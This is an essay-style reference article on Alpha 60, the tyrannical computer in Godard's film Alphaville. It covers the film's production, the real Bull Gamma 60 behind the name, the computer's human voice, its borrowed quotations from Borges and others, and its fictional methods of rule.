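# Alpha 60, the ruling computer in Godard's Alphaville

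## What is Alpha 60, and who built it?

Alpha 60 is the computer that governs the title city of *Alphaville*, a 1965 French film that Jean-Luc Godard wrote and directed. The citizens know it mainly as a voice. It lectures them, interrogates suspects, has people executed for acting illogically and removes words from the dictionary. Professor von Braun, a scientist, invented it, and his daughter Natacha works as one of its programmers.

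Godard was a leading director of the French New Wave, a group of filmmakers who admired American genre pictures and often shot their own films cheaply on real streets. *Alphaville*, his ninth feature in six years, is part detective film and part science fiction. Its hero, Lemmy Caution, is a tough secret agent from the novels of the British crime writer Peter Cheyney, and the American actor Eddie Constantine had already played him in a string of low-budget French thrillers. Godard's biographer Richard Brody, in a passage that Sabzian's *Alphaville* reprints, traces the computer to the 1964 Venice film festival, where the Italian director Michelangelo Antonioni suggested computers to Godard as a theme. Godard then visited computer firms in New York and France. He had also wanted to film Richard Matheson's vampire novel *I Am Legend* and Brian Aldiss's *Non-Stop*, which takes place on a spaceship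 the size of a city, but his producer turned down the first and the second would have cost too much.

In the story, Caution drives to Alphaville from the Outlands, outside the city's control, and checks into a hotel as Ivan Johnson, a reporter for *Figaro-Pravda*. His tasks are to find Henri Dickson, an agent who went in before him, to capture or kill von Braun, and to destroy Alpha 60. (BFI's *Jean-Luc Godard’s dystopian sci-fi classic Alphaville turns 50* includes destroying the computer among his orders; Dickson also urges him to do it.) He finds Dickson in a squalid hotel, where Dickson gives him a book of poems and then dies. Natacha von Braun, who does not know what the word "love" means, becomes his guide to the city, and he falls in love with her. Alpha 60 questions him, identifies him as a spy and condemns him to death. Caution escapes, shoots von Braun, leaves the computer to destroy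 itself over a riddle, and drives off with Natacha while the inhabitants stagger along the corridors.

### What the viewer sees and hears

Godard created Alpha 60 without building sets. In *Godard's best film*, a review from the autumn after the release, the critic Roud (1965) describes his use of long office corridors, whirling machines, floodlights that flash rhythmically in the "electronic nerve centres", and a grating, unvarying voice. The voice belonged to a man with a damaged larynx. For the close-ups of the computer, Godard and his cinematographer Raoul Coutard lit a small mechanical fan from below, according to the essay *Alphaville Forever*.

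Ordinary objects stand in for the rest of the city's technology. No Film School's *5 Lessons for Indies From Godard's 'Alphaville'* (2016) lists a jukebox used as a surveillance device, a travelling alarm clock used as a cordless telephone, and a set of call buttons from an apartment lobby used as a pay phone. Roud saw no trick shots or special effects in the film, but Watkin's lecture on it, *Michel Serres and film 4*, counts one, a switch to negative images when Alpha 60 breaks down.

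The photography is a large part of why these materials look like a computer's territory. Coutard explained the method in *Alphaville and the static mark problem*, recorded for Web of Stories in 2004. He used an Ilford film stock fast enough to shoot street scenes at night without added light. An English laboratory developed it in a special bath, because the French laboratory that had processed Godard's first feature, *Breathless*, did not want to set up its machines for a whole film. The streets therefore come out mostly black, with a few pools of light. When Godard cuts from them to a floodlit machine room, the glare is hard to look at, and Roud compared it to lasers.

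Viewers see consoles, lamps, a fan and doors, and hear a voice, but no single cabinet is Alpha 60. They can easily come to think that the machine is the whole building, or the whole city.

### The Bull Gamma 60

The name alludes to a real computer, the Gamma 60, which Compagnie des Machines Bull, the leading French manufacturer, announced in 1958 and first shipped in 1960. According to Smotherman's technical history, *Bull Gamma 60 (1958)*, twenty were built, and it was the first multithreaded computer, meaning that it could keep several strands of a program going at once. Its central memory completed a cycle in 10 microseconds, while an addition took around 100, so a controller called the "program distributor" sent an instruction to one specialised unit and, while that unit was busy, sent more instructions to others. One unit did decimal arithmetic, another binary logic, a third compared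 strings of data and a fourth translated between codes.

Installations of this kind were rare and took up several thousand square feet. Jones (2014), in *The Government is a Computer*, cites a census that found only 112 computers in continental Europe by 1962. Two thirds of them, about 75, were in France. Bull had more than 45 percent of the market. Utterson (2008), in *Tarzan vs. IBM*, which Watkin quotes at length, writes that Bull meant the Gamma 60 to rival American imports such as IBM's 705, and that its customers included the state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), and the national railways.

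Godard almost certainly had the Gamma 60 in mind. On 6 May 1965, the day after the French release, the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* printed comments on the film by a mathematician, Professor Kauffman, and a computer developer, Jacques Sauvan. According to Watkin, they already remarked that Alpha 60 was a version of the Gamma 60. The change of letter may be a joke. Gómez Muller (2020), in *Alphaville o la poesía insurrecta*, connects the city's name with the Alphas of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the caste bred to be clever and to govern. Huxley's Gammas are two ranks lower, so on that reading the new letter raises the machine's rank.

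Whether Godard filmed a Gamma 60 is less certain. Rialto Pictures, the film's distributor, says in a text quoted by No Film School that the crew filmed in Bull's own computer complex, among the Gamma 60's spinning tape reels and blinking consoles. TCM's *Alphaville* also lists the office of Machines Bull among the locations. But Roud, writing within months of the release, recognised the new Electricity Board building as "one of the computer centres", and Utterson places the core of the computer network in EDF's headquarters and facilities. EDF had owned a Gamma 60 but retired it in 1964 and switched to an IBM 7090. TCM dates the shoot to January and February 1965, so any large computer that the crew found running at EDF was probably American.

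These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Roud wrote "one of" and Godard used several buildings for Alpha 60's premises. Unifrance, which promotes French cinema abroad, lists two more for the interiors: the Maison de la Radio, then newly opened, where he shot a well-known scene with doors, and the Esso headquarters at La Défense, the business district then under construction just outside Paris. It is well established that the computer's name was borrowed and that Godard filmed in real offices. He likely filmed at Bull, since two sources say so, though neither cites a member of the crew. The main evidence that the reels and consoles on screen belong to a Gamma 60 is the distributor's description, which is plausible but is also publicity.

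When Caution asks about Alpha 60, Dickson compares it with its commercial forerunners, the big companies of earlier days. He names IBM, Olivetti, General Electric and "Tokyrama", which seems to be invented. In Gómez Muller's Spanish version of the dialogue, he adds that Alpha 60 is a hundred and fifty light years more powerful, which is comic-strip nonsense because a light year measures distance. The other three companies were real and in the news. General Electric had recently taken over Bull, and in August 1964 it also bought Olivetti's mainframe business.

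### Professor von Braun

In the story, one man, Professor von Braun (Howard Vernon), conceived Alpha 60. According to TCM, Godard originally wanted Roland Barthes, the French critic known for his studies of signs and language, for the role. In the Outlands the professor was called Leonard Nosferatu, but when Caution uses that name in Alphaville, he hears more than once that Nosferatu no longer exists. According to TCM, the name is a tribute to F. W. Murnau's silent vampire film *Nosferatu* (1922). It may also be a remnant of the vampire story that Godard's producer had refused, though nobody who worked on the film seems to have said so.

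Caution also knows that this man is the scientist who "had been sent to Los Alamos" (translated literally from Gómez Muller's Spanish). The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, built the atomic bombs of 1945.

The new surname is that of Wernher von Braun, the engineer who developed the V2 rocket for Nazi Germany and whom the United States recruited in 1945 for its ballistic missile programme. Gómez Muller takes the borrowing as deliberate, and it almost certainly is. Audiences in 1965 knew von Braun for his prominent post in the American space programme. He had no part in building the atomic bomb, however, so Godard's professor is a composite of von Braun and a Los Alamos weapons scientist. The surname also links the inventor of Alpha 60 to a man who had already worked for two governments, which may be why the film needs to explain so little about the professor's move to Alphaville.

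The street names follow the same pattern. Caution hears of an Enrico Fermi Street and a Heisenberg Boulevard, which is near a Mathematics Park. Fermi worked on the American atomic bomb, and Werner Heisenberg worked on Germany's wartime nuclear project.

Summaries of the film differ over who is in charge. In TCM's summary, von Braun rules Alphaville through the computer, while in Gómez Muller's, Alpha 60 governs and von Braun is its designer. The second is closer to what happens on screen, where Alpha 60 itself examines Caution and decides what to do with him. But von Braun also has real power, since he can offer Caution a galaxy to rule.

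### The future, or Paris in 1965?

Godard's working title was *Tarzan versus IBM*. Roud reports it in his review and connects it with the comic-strip side of the film, in which two of the agents who failed before Caution are Dick Tracy and Flash Gordon. Caution is the Tarzan of the title, a strong man from a less technical world. His opponent, IBM, was a real company that audiences could contact, so the title would have placed the film in the present before it began.

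Nearly everything around the computer does the same. Alphaville is recognisably Paris, with its ring road and shop signs. Caution drives a Ford overnight through what the dialogue calls intersidereal space. Roud admired the contrast between Alphaville's snowbound northern suburbs and its hot southern ones, and read it as part of a design built on extremes. Coutard recalled a more practical reason. They were filming in winter, when it rained on some days and snowed on others, so Godard decided to say that the rainy and snowy scenes took place in different quarters.

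The dialogue gives one usable date. Von Braun boasts that Alphaville is mastering a science that will make American and Russian control of atomic power "thirty years ago" look ridiculous. Gómez Muller infers that the story takes place within a few years of the film's making, but the line implies a somewhat wider gap. The United States had its first bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so thirty years later is 1975 to 1979, ten years or more after the shoot. TCM's synopsis puts the action in 1984, a date that probably owes something to George Orwell. These dates are all in the near future, but von Braun's line still places the story after 1965, so the film's locations are better evidence for Gómez Muller's view that it is set in the present.

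In a television interview when the film was released, Godard said that for him it was not a fiction film. He described Alphaville as a scientific and technical city dominated by electronics, where people no longer live and barely exist, "like ants". (The wording is again translated from Gómez Muller's Spanish.) Dickson uses nearly the same image when he tells Caution that Alphaville is a technical society like that of the termites and the ants. Godard then switched from "they" to "we", saying that we live only if we know how to see this. In another remark, quoted by Watkin, he contrasted himself with H. G. Wells, saying that he had not imagined society twenty years ahead and that his hero was a man from two decades earlier who comes upon the present day and "can't believe it".

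That remark reverses the usual plan of science fiction. Caution, with his trench coat and revolver, is a visitor from about 1945 who arrives in the audience's present.

Godard denied that he had made a work of fiction, yet he also called the film "a fable on a realistic ground", as Sabzian records. The two statements are compatible if they apply to different parts of the film, since the denial holds up well for the city of Alphaville but much less well for the computer that runs it. The offices, motorways, housing blocks and computer companies existed in 1965, and Godard thought that the people who drifted through them did too. But no computer of the time could conduct an interrogation or run a city. Programmers had to write most of the Gamma 60's instructions in a low-level code, unit by unit, and customers used the machine for payrolls and accounts.

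## Whose voice and whose words does Alpha 60 use?

No computer of 1965 could have spoken the part either, so Godard used the man with the damaged larynx. Accounts of him differ. The usual version, which goes back to Chris Darke's book on the film, is that cancer caused the damage and he spoke through a mechanical voice box. A review by Richard Williams, reprinted in Ciné-Real's *Alphaville (1965)*, describes him as an actor who had lost his larynx. Atcheson (2023), in *Zvuková dramaturgie ve filmu Alphaville Jean-Luc Godarda*, a Czech thesis on the film's sound, mentions damaged vocal cords and a voice box but no cancer. Welch-Larson (2024), in *People Have Become Slaves to Probability*, calls him only "an anonymous man". The film's credits name just three actors and don't identify him.

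In a rival story attributed to Roud, the man had been injured and had trained himself to speak again without any device. Roud doesn't tell this story in his 1965 review, where he just calls the voice "electronic".

The sound of the voice gives some evidence for both an artificial larynx and oesophageal speech. A person without a working larynx can hold an electric buzzer to the throat, which produces a steady drone. In oesophageal speech, the speaker swallows air and releases it so that the top of the gullet vibrates. This gives a low, rough voice, and the speaker has to stop often for more air. Alpha 60 croaks slowly, in short phrases with audible breaths between them, which fits the story of the retrained man. But the even delivery that struck Roud fits a device better, and the breaths don't rule one out, because some artificial larynxes used a reed driven by the speaker's breath. The question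 will stay open until someone identifies the speaker.

All these accounts agree that the voice is human. Atcheson stresses that Godard did not record an ordinary actor and add an effect afterwards, and that in 1965 there was no settled idea of how a computer should sound. Godard could therefore choose almost any voice, and he chose one in which the audience can hear the physical effort of speaking. Roud thought it would have sounded like a death-rattle if the delivery had been less monotonous.

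The mix puts Alpha 60's voice in front of the other sounds, which makes it harder to ignore and easier to hear than many of the people the computer governs. Atcheson describes how Godard's crew recorded on location with microphones that picked up sound from every side, and how Godard let background noise compete with the actors' lines when most directors would have turned it down. The soundtrack is mono, but Cineluxe describes layers of depth in it, like those in Phil Spector's pop records.

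According to Darke, the model was Fritz Lang's *The Testament of Dr Mabuse* (1933), a German thriller in which a gang takes its orders from a man behind a curtain. When two captives look behind it, they find a wooden cut-out and a loudspeaker. Mabuse, the criminal whose plans the gang carries out, is in an asylum and dies partway through the film, but the orders continue. The French critic Michel Chion, who discusses Lang's film in *The Voice in Cinema* (1982), used the term *acousmêtre* for a character the audience hears but cannot see, and who therefore seems to be everywhere and know everything. Chion thought that such a character loses its power once the film shows where the voice comes from, as Lang's film does. Godard never shows the source of Alpha 60's voice, so the computer keeps its power for nearly the whole film. BFI compares Alpha 60 at times to a "voice-of-God narrator", the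 unseen commentator of older documentaries.

### The opening line and the lecture

Much of what Alpha 60 says is quotation. More of its traceable lines come from Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine short-story writer and essayist, than from anyone else. SF Encyclopedia lists Borges and semantic theory among the film's many sources.

The film's opening words, spoken by Alpha 60, come from Borges's essay "Forms of a Legend". Reality is sometimes "too complex for oral communication", the computer says, but legend gives it a form in which it can spread all over the world (English version as quoted by Stafford for TCM). The essay is about the story of the Buddha, in which a sheltered prince learns about old age, sickness and death from three chance meetings outside his palace. Borges doubts that it happened so neatly. He writes that legend recreates reality in a way that is only accidentally false,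 and so it can travel from mouth to mouth. Godard dropped the remark about falsehood, so Alpha 60 recommends legend for how well it spreads and leaves open whether it is accurate. Late in the film, von Braun threatens Caution that he will become "something worse than dead", a legend.

Most of the other borrowings come in a lecture that Alpha 60 gives to citizens in a dark hall at the Institute of General Semantics. Viewers have already heard part of it from a pupil, Natacha. A quarter of an hour into the film, Caution tells her that her name is from the past, and she replies that in life there is only the present. Valle Corpas (2018), in *Memento vivere o cómo escapar de Alphaville*, points out that she is reciting from a course called "Programming and Memory". In the lecture, some seventeen minutes later, Alpha 60 says that nobody has lived in the past and nobody will live in the future;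 the present is the form of all life, and no harm can take it away. It compares time to an endlessly turning circle whose descending arc is the past and whose rising arc is the future. Caution says that he understood none of it.

These words are Arthur Schopenhauer's, almost exactly as Borges quotes the nineteenth-century German philosopher in "A New Refutation of Time". Schopenhauer meant them as a consolation: whoever is alive is always in the present, so death cannot take the present away. But Godard ended the quotation before Schopenhauer introduces a straight line that touches the top of the circle at one point. That point is the present, which does not move, and it is where the turning world meets the person who perceives it. Without the line, Alpha 60's version for the citizens leaves out the perceiver.

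The cut leaves the straight line out of the computer's lecture, which fits the rest of the film, whether or not Godard planned it. Roud noticed that circles in *Alphaville* stand for the computer's tyranny (the spiral staircases, the round hotel suite, the ring-shaped city), while its opponents talk about going straight ahead. One condemned man does so from the diving board where he is about to die.

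Alpha 60 then declares that everything has been said, unless words change their meanings and meanings their words. Gómez Muller traces this to *Clef de la poésie* (1944) by Jean Paulhan, a French critic and editor who wanted a rule for telling true statements about poetry from false ones. Paulhan's version reads: everything has been said, no doubt, *if* words had not changed their meanings, and meanings their words. He assumes they have changed, so there is always more to say. Alpha 60 treats the change as only a possibility, so by default everything has been said.

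The images support Paulhan's view. During this part of the lecture, Godard cuts to drawings, among them a man and a woman with the words "yes" and "no" in place of eyes. Alpha 60 goes on to say that people no longer grasp the meaning of words and expressions. They can understand a single word, or one detail of a drawing, but not the meaning of the whole. On the screen, Godard alters words to give them new meanings. He adds a letter to *amoureux* ("in love") so that it contains *âme* ("soul"), and splits *au secours* ("help") to leave *sec ours* ("dry bear"). Gómez Muller reads these puns as proof that words can still change their meanings, which the lecture treats as barely possible.

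He also prints, without a source, a sentence on religion from the same lecture. Alpha 60 asks whether it is not obvious that someone who usually lives on one side of suffering demands a different kind of religion from someone who usually lives on the other. The match is too close for chance with a passage in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), by the American psychologist and philosopher William James. In his lectures on "the sick soul", James supposes that people differ in their "pain-threshold", as they do in their sensitivity to noise, and wonders whether those who live on different sides of it might need different religions. The film's wording is firmer, with "obvious" where James writes only of how things appear and "demands" where he has "might need", although a French translation could account for some of that.

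Another line has a scientific source. Alpha 60 says that once we know the number one, we believe we know two, because one plus one equals two, and we forget that we must first know the meaning of "plus". The British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington made nearly the same remark in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), but with "and" in place of "plus". He was explaining why physicists who understand single particles may still not understand how matter is organised. The remark is odd coming from Alpha 60, since it amounts to a warning against calculating with units while ignoring how they are joined.

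Gómez Muller gives no source for Alpha 60's claim that "we" are alone and dreadfully unique, or for its sentence about the meaning of the whole. The flat, diagnostic tone of the second line suggests a medical book.

### Borges's refutation of time

"A New Refutation of Time" matters more than the other sources because Alpha 60 draws on it twice, in the lecture and in its last speech. Borges wrote it as two overlapping articles, from 1944 and 1946, and added a preface admitting that the title is a joke, since calling a refutation of time "new" assumes that time exists.

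Borges starts from the eighteenth-century philosophers George Berkeley and David Hume. Berkeley held that there is no matter behind our perceptions, because to exist is to be perceived. Hume applied the same reasoning to the mind and found no self behind the perceptions either, only one perception after another. Borges questions why Hume still assumes that perceptions follow one another in time. If neither a world nor a self holds them together, then a time that orders them is also something nobody perceives, so each moment is complete in itself. In Borges's example, a man learns that his lover was deceiving him while he was happily thinking of her loyalty. On this view the man is wrong to say "while", since no common time contained both the happiness and the betrayal.

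Borges then argues that two moments that are exactly alike are the same moment, and that a single such case would be enough to break the series of time. His example is an evening walk on the edge of Buenos Aires, when he came to a poor street with a pink wall and felt that this was the same moment as decades before, rather than a similar one.

An obvious objection is that calling a moment repeated means counting it twice, which brings back the series. Borges does not really answer this and instead takes back the whole argument. In the last paragraph, which begins "And yet, and yet," he calls the denial of time and of the self a secret consolation. He concludes that time cannot be undone, that he is made of it, and that, unfortunately, the world is real and he is Borges.

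Borges quotes the Schopenhauer passage shortly before this retraction. Alpha 60 therefore teaches the citizens a doctrine that Borges retracts about a page later, and its last speech comes from the paragraph where he retracts it. A viewer who recognised the essay during the lecture could have guessed how the computer would end.

### The first interrogation

People often wrongly credit Alpha 60 with quoting Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer: "The eternal silence of these infinite spaces frightens me." The mistake is understandable because lists of the film's allusions tend to leave out the speakers. For example, Unifrance's *Alphaville, une étrange aventure de Lemmy Caution* names Pascal, Nietzsche and the French philosopher Henri Bergson as sources for the interrogation scene without saying who quotes whom.

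Caution speaks the line in the dialogue. He sits in a small room while microphones swing around his head, and Alpha 60 asks what he felt as he crossed galactic space, a journey he made by driving a Ford. He replies that the silence of those infinite spaces frightened him, leaving out Pascal's word "eternal".

In the rest of the exchange, the computer again asks short questions and the suspect gives literary answers. Asked what the privilege of the dead is, he answers that it is to die no more, a line Unifrance attributes to Nietzsche without naming a work. Asked what turns night into light, he says poetry. When asked whether he distinguishes between the mysterious principles of knowledge and those of love, he replies that in his opinion there is no mystery in love. Alpha 60 decides that he is hiding something but cannot yet tell what, and lets him go for the time being.

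Poetry has almost vanished from the city, and Gómez Muller makes Caution's answer about it central to his reading of the film. *Alphaville* takes place almost entirely at night, which he interprets as an image of a life without meaning. The only daylight scene is the one in the hotel room where Natacha begins to recover her feelings and her memory. On this reading, Caution has told the computer quite early how it can be beaten, but Alpha 60 treats his answer like any other.

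Sources disagree about Caution's answer on religion. Unifrance has him say that he believes in "the immediate data of consciousness", while Gómez Muller has him say that he does not. The phrase comes from the title of Bergson's first major book (1889), known in English as *Time and Free Will*. Bergson distinguished the time that scientists measure, a row of identical points, from duration, which is time as a person lives it, with each moment affected by the ones before. He held that we are conscious of duration directly, before we start to measure.

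The positive version is very probably right. Alpha 60 has asked Caution what his religion is, and "I believe in..." is the natural reply. It also suits the story better, including Gómez Muller's reading, in which Caution defeats the computer with lived, subjective time. It would be strange for Caution to do that just after rejecting Bergson. With "I believe", his answer directly opposes the lecture a quarter of an hour earlier. Valle Corpas makes the same contrast when she describes the computer's circle as Bergson's scientific time, which does not last and from which nobody can pick out a moment to remember.

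Alpha 60's staff notice the difference. They diagnose Caution as a man who tends to return to the past and thinks more about what has been than about what will be.

### Why a machine opposed to poetry quotes writers

Natacha explains within the story how Alpha 60 gets its literature. She tells Caution that some people still write incomprehensible things, which used to be called poetry. They live in accursed districts and end up killing themselves, but Alpha 60 sometimes classifies and codes what they write. She adds that in such a well-organised place, their writing can always be useful for something. So Alpha 60 uses poems as raw material even though it is hostile to poetry.

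Welch-Larson argues that because Alpha 60 is a computer, it cannot conceive of anything new and is "only capable of recombination", so what came before determines its output. She connects this with feedback loops, in which a system takes its own output as its next input. In the lecture on time, for example, Alpha 60 recites Schopenhauer, Natacha recites Alpha 60, and the people the computer governs give answers it has already supplied.

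Her argument explains why so many of the computer's lines come from other people. It distinguishes Alpha 60 from its enemies less well, because Caution also recombines borrowed words. He draws on Pascal and Bergson to answer the interrogation, and when a taxi driver asks which way he wants to go, he replies with the title of Louis-Ferdinand Céline's novel *Journey to the End of the Night*.

Godard was open to the same charge, because if recombining existing material does not count as creation, then *Alphaville* does not count as creation either. Valle Corpas recounts how the Situationists, a group of radical artists and theorists around Guy Debord, dismissed his films as harmless combinations of interchangeable images and objects. She also cites the critic Jean-Luc Douin's joke that Godard was a "citationist" instead of a Situationist. Atcheson suggests that Alpha 60 may stand for cinema,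 a device that people built and that now directs their feelings.

The two speakers do differ in what they borrow and how they use it. The lines traced above to Alpha 60 are all prose, taken from essays, philosophy, psychology and popular science. Even its line about poetry comes from a theory of poetry, while the film gives Paul Éluard's poems to Caution and Natacha. Alpha 60's versions also tend to drop the original's qualifications, such as Borges's admission that legends are slightly false or James's "might". Caution uses quotations to report his own fear and beliefs, while Alpha 60 uses them to make claims about all life and everybody. It does not borrow a writer's "I" until its last speech.

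## How does Alpha 60 rule the city?

Alphaville acts on whatever Alpha 60 concludes, so the computer's claims about all life have practical effects. After the first interrogation, the chief engineer receives Caution at the computer centre and tells him that Alpha 60 calculates and foresees the consequences that Alphaville will then obey. (Dialogue taken from Gómez Muller is again translated from his Spanish.) The computer's work includes train and plane timetables, the electricity supply and the logistics of war, according to *Speaking about Godard* (Silverman and Farocki, 1998), a book of conversations about Godard's films.

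People in Alphaville do what Alpha 60 predicts, so its predictions come true and its record looks excellent. A correct forecast would come true whether or not anyone obeyed it. Caution complains that people have become slaves of probability. Anyone who does something improbable makes the forecast wrong, and the city usually gets rid of that person rather than revise the forecast.

### "Why" and "because"

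When Caution asks the engineer why the city works like this, the engineer tells him never to say "why", only "because". He says that in the lives of individuals and nations, everything is linked and everything is a consequence. This is determinism, the view that every event, including every human action, follows from earlier events. Gómez Muller argues that the engineer needs determinism because, if behaviour is only an effect of causes, an administrator who knows the causes can predict and manage it.

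Determinism alone would not rule out the word "why", since a determinist can still ask for causes. But "why" can also ask for a reason or a purpose, and the engineer has no use for that question. Natacha's answers show how people explain things without it. When Caution asks her why people look so sad and gloomy, she says that he asks too many questions, and that they lack electricity. Later, she has tears in her eyes because von Braun's bodyguards have beaten Caution, and a bystander asks whether she is crying. "No," she replies, "because it is not allowed." She treats the rule as proof that she is not crying, even though her tears are visible.

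People still break the ban on asking "Why?" Natacha herself asks it when Caution wants to know if she is afraid of death, and a seductress, one of the women the hotels provide for guests, later asks him "Why?" too. Silverman and Farocki treat the question as the first step in remembering, because a person who asks it has noticed that she has forgotten something.

Caution tells the engineer that not everything is consequence, since he is a free man. The engineer answers that this reply is meaningless. He says they know nothing about Caution; they record what Caution says, calculate and draw consequences.

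To call the reply false, he would have had to say what acting freely would be and then deny that Caution does it. Alpha 60 works with records and the conclusions it draws from them, and neither allows for a man who might act against his own record. The computer can store "I am a free man" as another thing Caution said, and perhaps work out what people who say such things tend to do next, but it cannot treat the sentence as a reason to doubt its calculation.

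The computer may simply lack data on Caution, who has just arrived under a false name. That would explain "we know nothing about you", but not why the engineer swallows a tranquilliser, since a remark with no meaning should not have upset him.

### Who gives the orders?

The film never shows von Braun overruling the computer or telling it what to conclude, though he has bodyguards and is the most distinguished guest at the public executions. BFI's *Big Screen Classics* (2025), like some other summaries, nonetheless puts him in charge, calling him "king of the city".

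The engineers maintain Alpha 60 but cannot check its reasoning. They admit to Caution that most of its formulas are too complicated for human minds, a point that Bright Lights Film Journal compares with religious faith. Watkin likewise sees the white-coated technicians as priests tending an idol. One of them assures Caution that nobody should be afraid of logic. Since the engineers cannot follow the machine's reasoning, they can only accept or refuse its conclusions, and refusing would count as acting illogically, a capital crime in Alphaville. Alpha 60 therefore holds day-to-day command. Von Braun might be able to redesign it or turn it off, but he never tries.

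Filmref's *Alphaville, 1965* adds that people have adapted to the computer's limited capacity, rather than the computer growing more like its creator. This helps explain how such crude logic can run a city, because the inhabitants have become simple enough for it to calculate.

As Caution and Natacha drive to a reception, Alpha 60's voice says that neither the capitalist nor the communist world wants to crush people through ideology or materialism, and that every organisation naturally aims to plan all its actions. Natacha finishes the speech aloud: "In other words, we minimize the unknown." Silverman and Farocki conclude that the voice in this scene comes from her own mind. If they are right, Alpha 60 does much of its governing without giving orders, because people already think in its words.

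### The "Bible"

Every hotel room contains a book that Natacha and Beatrice, the first seductress Caution meets, both call the Bible. Caution discovers that it is a dictionary of the words people may know. Roud notes that new editions come out daily.

Natacha stumbles over the word *conscience* in a line by Éluard. (Caution has handed her *Capital of Pain*, but Gómez Muller traces the line to a later collection, *Le dur désir de durer* (1946).) She searches the Bible, cannot find the word and concludes that nobody in the city knows what it means any longer. Words disappear almost every day, she says, because they are accursed, a term she also uses for the districts where the poets live. Sometimes new words that fit the new truths replace them. In the past two or three months she has lost some she was very fond of: "robin redbreast", "weep", "autumn light" and "tenderness".

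A government that punishes emotion has an obvious reason to delete "weep" and "tenderness", but the deletion of the robin and the autumn light is harder to explain. Gómez Muller suggests that they express an aesthetic relation to nature, a way of looking at something without wanting to use it. Watkin points out that the city has buttons for "winter" and "summer" but none for spring or autumn.

The French word *conscience* can mean either "conscience" or "consciousness", and English versions usually choose the first. Silverman and Farocki say that Godard clearly meant the second. Caution's answer about his religion supports them, since he borrows it from Bergson, who was writing about consciousness. If they are right, Natacha has lost the word for being aware of her own experience, which is a bigger loss than the word for a sense of right and wrong.

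The film shows the effect of such a loss in a hotel corridor scene, soon after she meets Caution. He asks whether nobody has ever fallen in love with her. She asks what that means, he thinks she is making a fool of him, and they both stop talking. Without the word, she can't answer him or ask herself whether she loves anyone. Much later, after Caution has supplied the word, she asks him what love is. He answers by caressing her, and she says she knows all about that, and calls it sensuality. "Sensuality", the nearest authorised word, now covers part of what "love" meant.

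Silverman and Farocki, borrowing from Freud, give the better account of the dictionary's power. On their view, a feeling survives without its word, but the person loses the ability to recall it and recovers that ability through speech. Bright Lights Film Journal claims instead that people can think only in the vocabulary available to them. Few linguists would accept so strong a claim, and the film does not support it. Natacha weeps over Caution before she understands "love". She can also list the deleted words, so a deletion takes months to work, if it works at all. The city can hardly do without "weep", because the bystander needs some such word to enforce the ban on crying.

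Everyday conversation closes off questions in a similar way. People in Alphaville announce that they are very well, thank you, before anyone has asked.

### General semantics and Newspeak

The Institute where Alpha 60 lectures shares its name with the real Institute of General Semantics, which the Polish-born engineer Alfred Korzybski founded in Chicago in 1938. Korzybski had set out general semantics in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He thought that people harm themselves by confusing words with things, and summed this up in the slogan that a map is not the territory. He taught students to attach dates and index numbers to words so that they would not assume that Smith in 1950 was the same as Smith in 1920. The movement was popular with science fiction writers. In A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, which the novelist Boris Vian translated into French in 1953, a giant machine tests citizens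 trained in these methods and decides their place in society. Godard may have learned the name through that novel.

Alpha 60 teaches nearly the opposite of Korzybski's doctrine. Korzybski defined human beings as "time-binders", who build on what earlier generations learned, while Alpha 60 tells its pupils that nobody has lived in the past. Korzybski also distrusted either/or logic, on which Alphaville depends. But both believe that changing how people speak will change how they think, and a government could easily misuse that belief.

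Kauffman and Sauvan, the scientists who commented on the film in *Le Nouvel Observateur*, came from a Centre of General Semantics, according to Watkin. They agreed with Godard that language was becoming poorer and syntax simpler. According to Jones, they thought this could turn people into robots, in a society that would judge art useless.

The more familiar comparison is with Newspeak, the official language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Its dictionary also shrinks, and one of the editors boasts that rebellious thoughts will become impossible because no words will exist to express them. Newspeak keeps "free" only for statements such as "this dog is free from lice", so Caution's reply to the engineer would have no meaning in it either. Orwell's editor knows what he is destroying and why, whereas Natacha knows only that words vanish and that some unspecified "they" replace them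 with new ones.

### The executions

Natacha takes Caution to a reception at an indoor swimming pool, a "light and sound" event at the Ministry of Dissuasion, according to Sketches of Time's *Swimmers About to Dive*. They watch from above. A row of condemned men waits at the side of the water. One at a time, they walk onto the diving board, gunmen shoot them, and they fall in. Women swimmers then jump on each man and stab him repeatedly, after which they perform handstands and somersaults and the guests applaud. (Bright Lights Film Journal has the men drown, but Roud, Silverman and Farocki, and Sketches of Time all describe the knives.)

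The men's crime is acting illogically. Natacha recognises one of them and says he wept when his wife died. Another shouts that the killers no longer see the truth, and that man's essence is love and faith, courage and tenderness, generosity and sacrifice. The city is trying to abolish at least two of the words he uses.

The pool killings happen on screen, but the audience learns of the second method of execution only from Caution's voice-over. He says he was crossing the theatre of executions, where the authorities normally seated people in the auditorium and electrocuted them in their chairs during a show. Large rubbish bins then took the bodies away to make room for the next group. He describes the routine but does not witness an electrocution. Gómez Muller connects the theatre with Auschwitz because the authorities run the killing as an industrial process, with attention to throughput.

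The pool is far from efficient. Watkin objects that the spectacle is too showy and too concerned with beauty for a city that supposedly runs on logic alone. Bright Lights Film Journal answers with an idea from Michel Foucault, the French historian of punishment. On this reading, the drilled swimmers display the state's control over bodies, down to their smallest movements. The ministry's name suggests deterrence, which would also make sense to a determinist, since fear is a cause like any other. But the guests at the reception, including von Braun, clap and hardly need deterring. Watkin's objection therefore has some merit, and the rulers seem to enjoy the show for its own sake.

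### Pills, hospitals and suicide

Milder controls keep most people in Alphaville from being executed on the diving board. Every hotel room comes with tranquillisers, which Beatrice points out along with the Bible, which is actually a dictionary. The engineers take tranquillisers too. Gómez Muller sees the pills and the dictionary as two treatments for the same anxiety, neither of which cures it. Caution notices almost at once that people look miserable.

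The seductresses work in numbered classes. Beatrice belongs to the third, and the woman who visits Dickson to the fourth or fifth. Sex is thus a hotel service with grades of quality, and it requires no feeling from anyone. The city also uses these women in arrests, where Alpha 60 evidently accepts laughter, an involuntary reaction, because it can plan when it happens. In Roud's description, a second-class seductress tells a joke from an official list, and someone hits the suspect over the head when he doubles up laughing.

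The women also carry control numbers. Caution finds one on a seductress, and then the number 508 on the back of Natacha's neck. According to Silverman and Farocki, Caution had assumed that only the most robotic inhabitants wore them, and finding one on a woman he is falling in love with changes his mind about the others.

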